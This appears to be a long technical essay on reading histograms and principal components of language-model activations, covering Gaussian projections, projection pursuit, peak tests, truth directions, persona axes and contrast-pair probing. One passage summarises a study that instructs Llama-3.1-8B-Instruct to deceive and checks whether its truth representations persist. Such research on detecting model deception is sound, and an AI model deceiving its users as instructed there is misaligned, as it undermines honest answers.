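Differences between the coordinates' means can produce extra peaks. In a model with 768 coordinates, each one supplies 0.13% of the pooled values. If one coordinate's mean is far from the others and it varies little, its values form a small separate peak. The two persistent outlier coordinates in GPT-2 could produce such peaks. The two large peaks in the last layer of Pythia-160M could have a similar cause, since half of the coordinates might be positive for nearly every text and the other half negative. The histogram would then have two peaks even though the texts do not fall into two groups.

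### Predicting the subject from the values

Pooled values carry some information about a text. The researcher who fitted the logistic distributions also tried to identify each sentence's subject and attribute from its pool of values. Using 80% of the sentences, the researcher estimated how common each value was in each layer for every combination of subject and attribute. For each remaining sentence, a program added up the logarithms of these estimates over all values and layers for each combination, then chose the combination with the highest total. The method used no information about which coordinate each value came from.

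It did best on Japanese, and fairly well on Spanish and on sentences in capital letters. For subjects, many of the F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that were correct with the share of cases found, were between 0.2 and 0.35. Guessing among ten equally common subjects would give about 0.1.

The researcher then repeated the prediction using only the values in the side peaks of the tails. This failed in the two smaller Pythia models. In the other four models, the average F1 score rose by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes, even though the method used tens of values per layer instead of many hundreds.

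The researcher suggested that the sizes of extreme values might carry meaning regardless of which coordinates they occur in. A simpler explanation is that particular coordinates respond to particular texts, and their values are large enough to remain recognisable in the pool. Shuffling each coordinate's values among the sentences would not distinguish these explanations, since it destroys the information in both cases. A better test would swap values between coordinates inside the running model, which should do little harm if only the sizes mattered.

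Japanese sentences also differ from English ones in punctuation, length and the number of tokens per word. Any of these differences could change the values, so high accuracy on Japanese does not necessarily mean that the tails represent language itself.

### Why most directions look Gaussian

A histogram along a single direction avoids mixing coordinates, but its shape depends on the direction. A commenter on the Conjecture survey expected random directions to look more Gaussian than others, and had often seen skewed or two-peaked histograms along directions that a network had learned under pressure to be sparse (rarely active).

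If concepts correspond to directions, the score along any one direction is a sum of contributions from many concepts. For independent contributions,

excess kurtosis of the sum = Σ s(i)² · κ(i),

where s(i) is the share of the score's variance that comes from contribution i, and κ(i) is the excess kurtosis of that contribution on its own. A concept that is present in 1% of tokens, and adds the same amount each time, has an excess kurtosis of about 95. A sum of ten such concepts with equal variance has 9.5, and a sum of 1,000 has 0.095, which is practically Gaussian. If one concept supplies 20% of the variance and 1,000 others share the rest, the figure is about 3.9. A Gaussian histogram therefore makes it unlikely that one rare concept dominates the direction, but a thousand rare concepts could be present.

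Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved a more surprising result. Under fairly mild conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian, even if the data are not. Take two activations x and y at random from the centred data, and scale the data so that their average squared length is d, the number of coordinates. The conditions for a standard Gaussian are

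|x|²/d ≈ 1 and x · y/d ≈ 0.

The activations have nearly equal lengths and are nearly perpendicular to each other. This is enough to make the scores of many activations along one random direction behave like independent draws from a single Gaussian. In a high-dimensional space, the score of a fixed activation x along a random direction is approximately Gaussian with variance |x|²/d, so activations of equal length all have the same distribution of scores. The scores of perpendicular activations are also nearly independent.

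In *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, Dümbgen and Zerial (2011) showed that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. If the activations vary in length but are still nearly perpendicular to each other, most projections are mixtures of Gaussians with different widths. Heavy tails can therefore appear along a single direction for much the same reason as in a pooled histogram. The theorems apply in the limit of infinitely many dimensions, but *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions for a fixed number of points and dimensions.

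Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates is 1 or −1 at random. Each coordinate's histogram has two spikes with nothing between them. The histogram along a typical random direction, however, is almost perfectly Gaussian, with a kurtosis only about 0.0015 below the Gaussian value of 3.

Separate groups can disappear in the same way. Suppose two groups are ten standard deviations apart along some direction, and the noise is equal in all directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between that direction and a random one is typically about 0.016. Along the random direction, the groups are about 0.16 standard deviations apart, so a histogram would not show the split. Dümbgen and Zerial warn against concluding that data are Gaussian because several projections look that way.

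Real activations often violate the conditions. Massive activations are much longer than the rest and nearly parallel to each other. In the earlier example, ordinary activations had a length of about 32 and massive ones lay 3,000 away. Along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, ordinary scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the massive tokens would typically form a tiny clump about 47 from the mean. A histogram along almost any direction would then show a bell shape with distant outliers.

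The theorem does not cover histograms along principal components, because these are not random directions. PCA favours directions along which large groups are far apart, since the distance between the groups adds to the variance. A Gaussian histogram along PC1 is therefore better evidence against a large split than a Gaussian histogram along a random direction, but it gives no information about splits along other directions.

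### Directions found by searching

If most directions look Gaussian, it is tempting to search for one that doesn't. Such a search is projection pursuit, and with too few activations it can find almost any shape in noise. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied pure Gaussian noise with d coordinates and n points. They found three cases, depending on what happens to d/n as both numbers grow:

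- If d/n grows without limit, some direction gives a histogram that approximates any chosen distribution.
- If d/n approaches a fixed positive number, some shapes are impossible, but many that are far from Gaussian can still appear.
- If d/n approaches zero, every direction gives a Gaussian histogram.

With more coordinates than points, the equations for any chosen set of scores have many solutions. The only difficulty is that a direction must have length 1. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction and the chosen scores have variance s², the shortest solution has a squared length of about

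s² · n/(d − n).

This is at most 1 if s² is no greater than d/n − 1. If the solution is too short, one can lengthen it without changing the scores by adding a component perpendicular to all the points. With 1,024 points and 4,096 coordinates, one can therefore choose any shape with a variance up to about 3. With 85 points, the limit is about 47.

With more points, histograms of projected noise must stay closer to a Gaussian. Huang and colleagues describe this limit using the Wasserstein distance, which here is the smallest root-mean-square distance the points must move to turn one histogram into the other. *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit* (Zhou and Montanari, 2022) studies the limits on projections of the same kind of noise. For n points with d coordinates, the histogram along any one direction is at most about √(d/n) from a standard Gaussian. Two equal spikes at −1 and 1 are 0.64 from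 a Gaussian, so with 4,096 coordinates, pure noise can produce them only if there are fewer than about 10,100 points. With 409,600 points, the histogram can be at most about 0.1 from a Gaussian.

The first theorem of Bickel and colleagues concerns data without any groups. A projection that shows clear clusters would exist even if all the cells in a study were of one type, so finding one is not evidence of different cell types. *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019) nevertheless presents the theorem as helpful to single-cell studies and as a guarantee that some projection will display different cell types.

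The same danger exists in a study of activations from a few dozen prompts. A direction trained to separate two kinds of prompt will usually give two distinct peaks for the prompts it was trained on, so the histogram should show activations from held-out prompts.

Bickel and colleagues found an exception for directions that involve only a few coordinates. These look Gaussian in noise even when d/n is a fixed positive number, because there are far fewer of them to search. Restricting the search to such directions makes little sense for the residual stream, whose axes have no special role, but it is more natural for the hidden units of an MLP, where each coordinate passes separately through a nonlinear function. A strongly non-Gaussian histogram for a single hidden unit is therefore much harder to dismiss as an accident of the search.

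### When a concept makes two peaks

Even along the right direction, a concept often leaves only one peak. Suppose that half of the tokens have a property and half do not, and that the scores of both groups are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Put the two means at −a and a. The combined density is

f(x) = ½ [φ(x − a) + φ(x + a)],

where φ is the density of a Gaussian with mean 0. There are two peaks only if the density has a dip at 0, which means that it curves upwards there. Its second derivative at 0 is

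f″(0) = φ(a) · (a² − σ²)/σ⁴.

This is positive only if a is greater than σ. The means must therefore be more than 2σ apart.

If the two means are exactly 2σ apart, the histogram has one broad peak, slightly flatter than a Gaussian. But a threshold halfway between the means is 1σ from each, so it sorts 84% of the tokens correctly. The next table gives the same figures for other distances.

| Distance between means | Peaks | Height of the middle compared with the peaks | Sorted correctly | Kurtosis |
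|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | One | – | 69% | 2.92 |
| 2σ | One | – | 84% | 2.50 |
| 3σ | Two | 64% | 93% | 2.04 |
| 4σ | Two | 27% | 98% | 1.72 |

A researcher who looks only for two peaks would discard many useful directions. A network may also combine evidence from several such directions. If ten directions each separated the groups by 1σ, with independent noise, their combined separation would be √10σ, or about 3.2σ. A threshold on the sum would sort 94% of the tokens correctly, even though none of the ten histograms would have two peaks.

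When labels are available, it is better to draw a separate histogram for each group on the same axes. This makes it easy to see two bell curves even when their centers are only 1σ apart. The histograms should use the same bins, and if the groups differ in size, each histogram should show shares of its own group instead of counts.

A histogram can have two peaks even when the data don't form two groups. For example, points spread evenly around a circle give two peaks when projected onto one axis. Along PC1, the smaller peak can consist entirely of massive tokens. The quickest check is to read a random sample of the texts from each peak and some from the dip between them. If the texts change gradually from one side to the other, the two groups are probably an artefact of how the scores bunch together.

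### Rare properties

Most properties of a text are rare. Suppose that 1% of tokens have a property that raises their score by 4σ, while the other 99% are Gaussian around zero. The rare group makes a shoulder in the histogram rather than a second peak, because the tail of the large group falls faster than the rare group rises.

In a histogram of a million tokens with bins 0.1σ wide, the tallest bar holds about 39,500 tokens and the bar at 4σ holds about 410. Without the rare group, the bar at 4σ would hold about 13 tokens, so the group makes it about 30 times as tall. The bar is still hard to see because it is only 1% as high as the tallest one, or one millimetre in a plot ten centimetres high.

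Plotting the counts on a logarithmic axis solves this. Equal distances then represent equal ratios, and a Gaussian becomes a downward-opening parabola. The bar at 4σ would be easy to see, one and a half powers of ten above the parabola. The axis also helps compare a logistic distribution with a Gaussian, because the logistic's exponential tails appear as straight lines. Empty bins leave gaps because zero has no logarithm, but gaps in the far tail are mostly due to chance when counts are small.

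The property would be easy to detect. A threshold at 3σ would catch 84% of the tokens that have it, and 86% of the tokens above the threshold would have it. At a shift of 5σ, these tokens would finally form their own peak, but it would be only 1% as high as the main one.

The tails can also contain the values that most affect the model's output. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons, or hidden MLP units, of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had most of their influence when their values were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in each pass increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. On a linear axis, the tall middle of a neuron's histogram would therefore draw attention to the values that matter least. This need not be true of directions in the residual stream, which have no nonlinear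 function of their own.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) shows how describing the tails badly can cause practical problems. The researchers wanted to estimate how often a model would produce very rare tokens. One of their methods fits a distribution to a sample of activations and then generates artificial activations from it. A Gaussian can closely match the middle of a histogram and still produce far too few of the extreme activations that lead to the rare tokens. Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom worked better, though the researchers describe it as a tuned compromise.

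### Bins and outliers

Plotting software usually divides the range from the smallest to the largest value into equal bins. Suppose ordinary values have a standard deviation of 1 and the largest value is 3,000. With 50 bins, each bin is about 60 wide, so all the ordinary values fall into one bin and the plot shows one tall bar and an apparently empty axis.

Automatic rules do not solve the problem by themselves. Scott's rule chooses a bin width of

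3.49 × (standard deviation) / n^(1/3).

Scott's rule sets the bin width to 3.49 standard deviations divided by the cube root of the number of values. For a million values from a standard Gaussian, the width is 0.035, which is reasonable. But if one value in a thousand is 3,000, the overall standard deviation rises to about 95 and the bin width to 3.3, so nearly all of the ordinary values fall into two or three bars. The Freedman–Diaconis rule replaces 3.49 standard deviations with twice the interquartile range, which is the range of the middle half of the values and is barely affected by outliers. The bins are then 0.027 wide, but covering the whole range takes about 111,000 of them.

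The simplest way to handle outliers in a histogram is to plot only the range between, say, the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles, and to state how many values lie outside it and how far out they extend. A second panel can show the outliers. Deleting them without a note would hide the most unusual tokens in the sample.

Bins can also be too narrow. If values fall into bars by chance, a bar with c values has a typical error of about √c, which is 10% of a count of 100 and 33% of a count of 9. For 85 prompts, Scott's rule gives bins about 0.8 standard deviations wide, so the histogram has fewer than ten bars. Narrower bins would give a jagged outline with several accidental peaks.

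Rounding can cause a different kind of jaggedness in pooled histograms. Many models store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart. With bins 0.01 wide, some bins in that range would be empty even if the underlying distribution were smooth. Scores along a principal component are sums over many coordinates, so they usually don't have this problem if the software computes them in higher precision.

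A density estimate replaces the bars with a smooth curve. It puts a small bell curve of width h on each value and averages them:

density at x = (1/n) Σ (bell curve of width h, centred on value i).

A kernel density estimate removes the arbitrary edges of the bins, but the choice of bandwidth h has the same effect as the bin width. Smoothing adds h² to the variance of each group. Two equal groups with a standard deviation of 1 and means 2.2 apart have two true peaks. With h = 0.5, each group's standard deviation rises to √1.25, and the estimate shows only one peak because the means would have to be more than 2.24 apart to produce two.

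Too small an h produces false peaks, particularly in the tails. A million Gaussian values include only about 63 beyond 4σ, and each isolated one makes a bump. The side peaks in the GPT-2 and Pythia histograms could be false for this reason, since the researcher found them by running a peak-finding program on density estimates. The researcher chose settings that were more likely to miss real peaks than to produce false ones. The number of peaks on the right stayed fairly constant through the layers, but their heights and positions shifted, so the steady count is only weak evidence that the peaks are real. Even real peaks could come from a few unusual coordinates.

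### Measuring shape with numbers

With thousands of directions to examine, researchers need a way to find the unusual histograms, and kurtosis is a common choice. Two equal groups lower it, as the table of distances shows, so groups can be found by looking for directions of minimum kurtosis. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* traces this idea to Peña and Prieto in 2001. A rare group raises kurtosis instead. The 1% of tokens shifted by 4σ raise it to about 4.8, although they don't form a peak.

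Between these cases, kurtosis can fail to show that there are two groups. If the smaller group has about 21% of the tokens, the kurtosis is exactly 3 at any distance between the means, even when the groups don't overlap. Skewness, which measures asymmetry, would reveal such a split. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, so it is zero for any symmetrical histogram. The rare group in the example gives a skewness of about 0.5. This distinguishes it from a mixture of two distributions with the same mean but different widths, which has a similar kurtosis but no skewness.

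Both measures are very sensitive to outliers. If 767 of an activation's 768 values are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the last is 50, the kurtosis is about 450. Without that one value, it is about 3. Ranking directions by kurtosis may therefore only show which ones contain the most extreme tokens. Repeating the calculation without the top and bottom 0.1% of values shows how much the result depends on them.

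The dip test looks for more than one peak directly. As *Z-Dip* (2025) explains, Hartigan and Hartigan introduced it in 1985. It compares the cumulative distribution F of the data, which gives the share of values up to each point, with all distributions G that have a single peak:

dip = smallest possible value, over all G, of the largest gap |F(x) − G(x)|.

A large dip means that no single-peaked distribution comes close to the data. The test needs no bins and does not assume that the groups are Gaussian, but its cutoff depends on the sample size. *Z-Dip* proposes a standardised version with the same cutoff for all sizes and a correction for distortions in very large samples.

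The dip test often misses real groups. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) applied it to generated datasets in which a response either changed gradually or switched between two states. The test detected more than one peak in none of the 12,000 gradual datasets, but in only 18 of the 600 two-state datasets. A negative result from such a test is weak evidence that there is only one group.

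The dip test can miss groups partly because distinct groups don't always form separate peaks. Two equal Gaussian groups less than 2σ apart have a single peak, so the test cannot detect them however large the sample is. Small peaks are also hard to detect. A side peak with 1% of the values can change the cumulative share by at most 0.01 at any point, so the dip cannot be larger than that. With 1,000 values, the cutoff at the 5% level is about 0.015, so the test has almost no chance of detecting such a peak.

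Another approach is to fit both a single Gaussian and a mixture of two, then compare how well they describe the data. The *Cross-Entropy Audit* uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) for this,

BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L),

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of values, and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted distribution. A lower BIC is better. A single Gaussian has two parameters and a mixture of two has five, so the first term penalises the mixture for its flexibility.

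Comparing the fit of a single Gaussian with that of a mixture of two can detect groups that are too close together to form two peaks, but it can also find groups that don't exist. With a large sample from a logistic distribution, the comparison will favour the mixture, because a narrow and a wide Gaussian with the same mean match the distribution's heavy tails better than a single Gaussian. The fitted means help distinguish these cases. If they are nearly equal, the mixture describes the tails, and there is no reason to divide the tokens into two kinds.

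## Whether concepts lie along the leading components

PCA ranks directions by variance, but a network can encode a concept clearly along a direction with little variance. Whether a concept appears on PC1 depends on the network, the sample, and everything else that varies in the sample.

### The variance that a concept adds

Suppose that a fraction q of the inputs have some property, and that the average activation with the property differs from the average without it by a vector δ. By the same calculation as for massive tokens, the difference between the groups adds

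q(1 − q)|δ|²

to the variance along δ. For most concepts, |δ| is far smaller than it is for massive tokens.

Suppose the variance within each group is 1 in every direction except a nuisance direction, such as text length, which has a variance of 10 and is perpendicular to δ, the difference between the group means. If |δ| is 5, a threshold halfway between the means is 2.5 standard deviations from each and classifies 99.4% of the inputs correctly. If half of the inputs have the property, the variance along δ is 1 + 25/4 = 7.25, so PC1 is the nuisance direction and its scores contain no information about the concept. If only 1% of the inputs have the property, the variance along δ is 1.25, hardly more than in directions that encode nothing.

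| Inputs with the property | Variance along δ at distance 5 | Distance needed to overtake the nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.25 | 6 |
| 10% | 3.25 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.25 | 30 |

The threshold sorts each group equally well in all three rows. (In the last row one would probably move it up, since 38% of the inputs above it would be false alarms.)

With a finite sample, PCA might not find the rare concept at all. With 4,096 coordinates, the excess variance of 0.25 would stand out from noise only with more than about 67,000 independent activations. Far fewer are needed if they are labelled. The difference between the average of 1,000 activations with the concept and the average of 1,000 without it would typically be about 30 degrees away from δ, which is close enough to sort 98.5% of new activations correctly.

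A probe's accuracy depends on the ratio between |δ| and the spread along δ, whereas PCA ranks directions by their variance alone. If |δ| is 0.5, the standard deviation along it is 0.1, and the other directions are unchanged, the accuracy is still 99.4%. But with q at 0.5, the variance along δ is only 0.07, which would make the concept's direction the last of the 4,096 components.

### True and false statements

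Truth is probably the best-known example of a concept that lies along the leading components. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" through LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the punctuation mark that ended each statement and applied PCA to each set of statements separately. True and false statements formed separate groups on PC1 and PC2.

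Marks and Tegmark gave all the statements in a dataset the same template and topic to keep the nuisance variance low. If about half of the statements were true, q(1 − q) was also near its maximum of 1/4. Small changes could spoil the result. When the researchers recorded the last word of the statement instead of the punctuation mark after it, the top components sometimes tracked the word itself. Statements ending in "China", for example, formed one cluster whether they were true or not. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing numbers formed clusters based on features such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

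A component that separates true from false statements may not represent truth. For the city statements, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave to the text, so a component representing how likely the text was would also have separated true from false statements quite well. For the negated statements ("The city of Tokyo is not in Japan"), the correlation was −0.63, so comparing the two sets can help show whether a component represents truth or likely text.

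In the 13-billion-parameter model, the separating directions for the city statements and their negations pointed in opposite ways in early layers, were roughly perpendicular at layer 12, and lined up in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model encodes two features, truth and something like close association, as between "Beijing" and "China". Call their directions a and b. True and false city statements then differ by a + b. For negated statements the difference is a − b, because the false ones contain the closely associated pair. If a and b are perpendicular, the cosine between the two differences is

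(|a|² − |b|²) / (|a|² + |b|²).

The cosine is near −1 when association is a much larger feature than truth, 0 when the two are equal, and near 1 when truth is much larger. This matches the sequence through the layers. PCA on the city statements alone would show a clean split in all three cases, so readers could not tell from the plot which feature caused the split.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, repeated the exercise with more varied text. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge statements as true or false, and recorded the activation at the last token before its answer. For the city statements, true and false were almost linearly separable on PC1 and PC2 by layer 14 and stayed apart to the last layer. This held whether the researchers instructed the model to be honest, instructed it to deceive, or did neither. In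 two open-domain collections, one of claims written by GPT-3 and one of factual statements on many subjects, the same procedure showed true and false statements overlapping in every layer.

Long and colleagues attribute the overlap to differences in wording and sentence structure, which dominate the variance when sentences are longer and more diverse. The formula is consistent with this explanation, but the model was also less accurate on the open-domain statements. With neutral instructions, it judged 75% to 76% of them correctly, compared with 97% of the plain curated statements. Because PCA does not use the labels, wrong judgements alone would still leave two clusters, each with about three-quarters of its points in one colour. Uncertainty could remove the split if activations for statements the model was unsure about lie between the two groups and so shorten δ. Colouring the points by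 the model's own answers and leaving out uncertain answers would help to separate the two explanations.

The truth direction still seems to be present in varied text. Marks and Tegmark fitted PC1 to the city statements and projected other datasets onto it, including diverse ones they had not curated. This component separated true from false statements in several of them. Probes that Long and colleagues trained on simple statements also kept some of their accuracy on the open-domain collections. To plot truth in varied text, a researcher would therefore do better to fit the component on a narrow, balanced dataset and then project the varied text onto it.

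### Personas

Averaging activations can also reduce nuisance variance, as a narrow template does. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *The Assistant Axis* to study the personas a chat model can adopt and how they relate to its usual role as a helpful assistant. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan. For each role, each model answered the same 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 responses. The researchers used a second model to score how fully each response played its role. After discarding the failures, they averaged the middle-layer activations over the response tokens and ran PCA on the resulting 377 to 463 average vectors.

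In all three models, PC1 ran from fantastical characters to professional roles that resemble an assistant. The roles' positions along PC1 correlated above 0.92 between any two models. The researchers then projected the model's default behaviour onto the components. The default assistant was 3% of the range from one end of PC1, but at least 27% from either end on each of the next nine components.

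If responses within a role vary independently, averaging 1,000 of them divides the variance within that role by 1,000 but leaves the differences between roles unchanged. In the worked example, this would reduce the nuisance variance from 10 to 0.01. Using the same questions for every role also kept differences in topic out of the averages. Conditions are less favourable in ordinary conversations. In 18,777 responses to real chat messages, the persona components together accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

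The table's design may also have helped put this axis first. Each role could supply two averages, one from responses in which the model fully became the character and one from responses in which it still identified itself as an AI. With 275 roles and at least 377 averages, the table has at least 102 averages of each kind, or 27% of the total. So q(1 − q) for the difference between speaking as an AI and speaking as someone else was at least 0.20, close to the maximum of 0.25. Running PCA only on the averages from full role-play would show how much this mattered. A second run with 240 character traits instead of roles gave a similar PC1, from calm and methodical to flippant and bitter, but it used the same procedure.

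PC1 could also partly reflect writing style. The researchers ran the Gemma chat model's responses through its base model, the version before training as an assistant, and found nearly identical components. They conclude that base models probably already contain these persona axes. But the base model processed the same text, so its components may only reflect differences in style, such as those between a bard's prose and a consultant's.

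Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis instead of PC1 for most of their later experiments. They defined this axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over fully played roles. In the middle layer of each model, its cosine with PC1 was above 0.71. That is far higher than would be expected by chance in thousands of dimensions, but it still allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees between the two directions. They recommend the difference of averages for other models because PC1 is not guaranteed to match the axis there.

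The later components were less consistent across models. PC2 seemed to run from collective to individual characters in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic ones in Gemma. Gemma's PC3 had almost nothing in common with PC3 in Qwen or Llama. Even when PC1 has a clear meaning, the components after it may need a separate interpretation in each model.

### Training order and word length

Language models also encode properties that hardly anyone would think to look for. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, trained Llama-3.2-1B further on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They replaced every name with a made-up alias so the model could not use what it had learned about these people in earlier training. Afterwards, they asked about the aliases in a new form and recorded the activations. A probe could distinguish aliases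 in the first set from those in the sixth with about 90% accuracy, even for aliases the probe had not been trained on.

PCA did not show this difference. In a run with only two sets, PC1 explained less than 7% of the variance, PC2 less than 6%, and the first ten components together less than 30%. On a plot of PC1 and PC2, the two sets overlapped completely. Each set had 8,000 aliases, so q was 0.5 and rarity cannot explain the overlap. The difference between the sets must have been small compared with the other variation in the activations.

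For two Gaussian groups of equal size, an accuracy of 90% means that the averages are 2.56 standard deviations apart. The variance along the probe's direction is then 1 + 2.56²/4, or about 2.6 times what it is within each group. If the activations vary little in that direction to begin with, 2.6 times as much is still very little. (The 90% comes from the six-set run, so the sum only illustrates the size of the effect.)

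Averaging also moved the signal into the leading components for Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who averaged the activations for each of the six sets and applied PCA to the six averages. PC1 had 72% of the variance among the averages and PC2 had 10%, and the averages formed a slightly curved line. These two components held only 1.13% of the variance of the individual activations. The curve alone is weak evidence that the activations encode training order, since a random walk with six points would give 64% and 17% and would also bend. The probe's accuracy on new aliases is much stronger evidence.

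*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) looked for relations between words, such as the one between a country and its capital. If a model encodes this relation as a direction, the step from "Austria" to "Vienna" should be parallel to the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern". The researchers computed such differences for many word pairs in Gemma-2-2b. At layer 0, PC1 of the differences mainly tracked an irrelevant property, how much longer one word's last token was than the other's.

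Subtracting one word in each pair from the other may make the problem worse. If the two lengths vary independently, their difference has twice the variance of either one. A relation shared by every pair adds the same vector to every difference, and centring removes it. PCA on country–capital pairs alone would therefore remove the direction the researcher wanted to find. With several relations in one table, PCA can at least show how they differ.

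Li and colleagues dealt with word length by using linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses group labels to find directions where variance between groups is large relative to variance within them. In the worked example with q at 0.5, this ratio is 6.25 for the concept and 0 for the nuisance direction, so LDA would rank the concept first. For the word pairs, LDA produced much cleaner clusters and parallelograms. Layer 0 is probably an unusually bad place for PCA, because activations there still depend mostly on the single token. The researchers found relations easier to separate in the middle layers.

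### Concepts and the output vocabulary

These examples could be unrepresentative, since researchers tend to publish concepts that are either strikingly visible or strikingly hidden. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) is a broader study of 27 concepts in 17 models. Each concept is a contrast between paired words, such as verb forms, male and female terms, countries and capitals, or the same word in two languages. For each concept, the researchers averaged the difference between the paired words' final-layer activations.

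They compared these directions with the spectrum of the output vocabulary matrix, not the spectrum of the activations. This matrix has one row for every token, and the model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's row with the final activation. The matrix's leading directions are those along which its rows are largest, and they may differ from the directions in which activations vary most.

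For each concept, Acharya and colleagues computed the squared cosine between its direction v and each eigenvector u(i), which is the share of the concept's squared length along that eigenvector. They added up these shares, starting from the largest eigenvalue, until they reached one half:

(v · u(1))² + (v · u(2))² + … + (v · u(k))² = ½, with v of length 1.

They then recorded how much of the matrix's total variance the first k eigenvectors contained. The average was 0.926 for the concepts and 0.758 for random directions. A random direction spreads evenly over all the eigenvectors, so it reaches one half at the middle of the list, and the eigenvectors up to that point contain about three-quarters of the variance. The higher figure for concepts means they lie more in low-variance directions than random directions do.

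Three of the 17 models were exceptions. In OLMoE-1B-7B, the figure was 0.620 for concepts and 0.736 for random directions, so the concepts lay more in high-variance directions. Llama-3.2-1B had a slight difference of the same kind, 0.738 compared with 0.748, and in Llama-3.2-3B there was practically no difference. (The text of the study calls OLMoE the only model with a negative gap, but its full table also has one for Llama-3.2-1B.)

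The study also uses a second measure, which is negative when a direction leans towards low variance. It was negative for the concepts in all 17 models. This is not strong evidence that concepts favour low variance, because random directions also scored negative wherever the study reports them, between −0.16 and −0.21. OLMoE's concepts scored −0.08, closer to zero than any of the reported scores for random directions.

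Acharya and colleagues were concerned that the result might arise because subtracting one word's activation from another's cancels whatever the two words share. They therefore repeated the measurement with SAE directions in three models and with probes in two. The scores were again negative, but the probes scored close to chance. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes scored −0.185 and random directions scored −0.175.

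The results are stronger evidence about the model's output than about PCA plots. Moving the final activation a distance s along v changes each token's score by s times the dot product of v with that token's row. If the rows vary little along v, the move has little direct effect on the next token. The activations could still vary greatly along v, which would put v near their own leading components. Acharya and colleagues warn that PCA plots may miss concepts, but they acknowledge that the activations' own spectrum could look different. Their concepts are limited to single words and simple contrasts, so the result may not apply to concepts like honesty or sarcasm.

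Li and colleagues made the more relevant comparison for SAE directions in Gemma-2-2b. They computed an average rank for each direction f of length 1 among the n principal components of the activations:

score = (1/n) Σ i · (v(i) · f)².

The score is close to 0 for a direction along the first components, close to 1 for one along the last, and about 0.5 for a random direction. When the researchers sorted the SAE directions by how often they were active, the scores dipped in the last third of the list, which means those directions lay closer to the leading components. Where a learned direction lies in the spectrum thus seems to depend on how often it is active, and there may be no single answer for all concepts.

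### Finding true answers without labels

If a concept could be made to dominate the variance, PCA would find it without any labels. This would be especially useful for truth, because people may want to know what a model has learned about questions they cannot answer themselves. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed using contrast pairs. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No", and recorded an activation for each.

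One of their methods used PCA. It standardized the activations for the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that the answer word itself would not dominate. It then subtracted each question's "No" activation from its "Yes" activation, applied PCA to the differences, and sorted the questions by whether their PC1 score was above or below zero. Since the sign of a component is arbitrary, the researchers still needed outside information to tell which side meant "Yes".

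Contrast pairs change the balance of variance considerably. In the worked example, suppose that the nuisance with variance 10 is a property of the question, such as its length, and is therefore the same in both texts. Subtraction cancels it. The remaining noise is independent in the two texts, so its variance doubles from 1 to 2. If the correct answer is yes, the "Yes" text is true and the "No" text is false, and the difference is δ plus noise. If the correct answer is no, it is −δ plus noise. The two groups are now 10 apart instead of 5, and with equal numbers of each the variance along δ is

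2 + ¼ · 10² = 27.

No other direction has a variance above 2, so truth becomes PC1 by a wide margin.

The main method in the same work, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe instead of using PCA. The probe learns to give the two texts probabilities that add up to 1, as those of a statement and its negation should, and to avoid giving both one half. The consistency requirement seems to have contributed little. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) cites a calculation by Emmons that the PCA method was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. In the paper's own tests, the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

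Farquhar and colleagues also proved that the requirement cannot distinguish truth from other properties. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, even an arbitrary one, a probe can satisfy the requirement perfectly by assigning probability 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training would find them, so the researchers also ran experiments.

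The prompts in the first experiment asked whether a film review was positive or negative. With the normal prompts, PCA on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, sorted the reviews well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. PC1 now separated the prompts by the added word, and its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

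This happened even though both texts of a pair ended in the same word. If the word had only added a fixed vector to each activation, subtraction would have cancelled it, so the word must have altered the difference between the "positive" and "negative" texts. Subtracting the overall mean removes the average of that difference but leaves the gap between its values for "banana" and "shed". Contrast pairs therefore remove only nuisances whose effect is the same in both texts.

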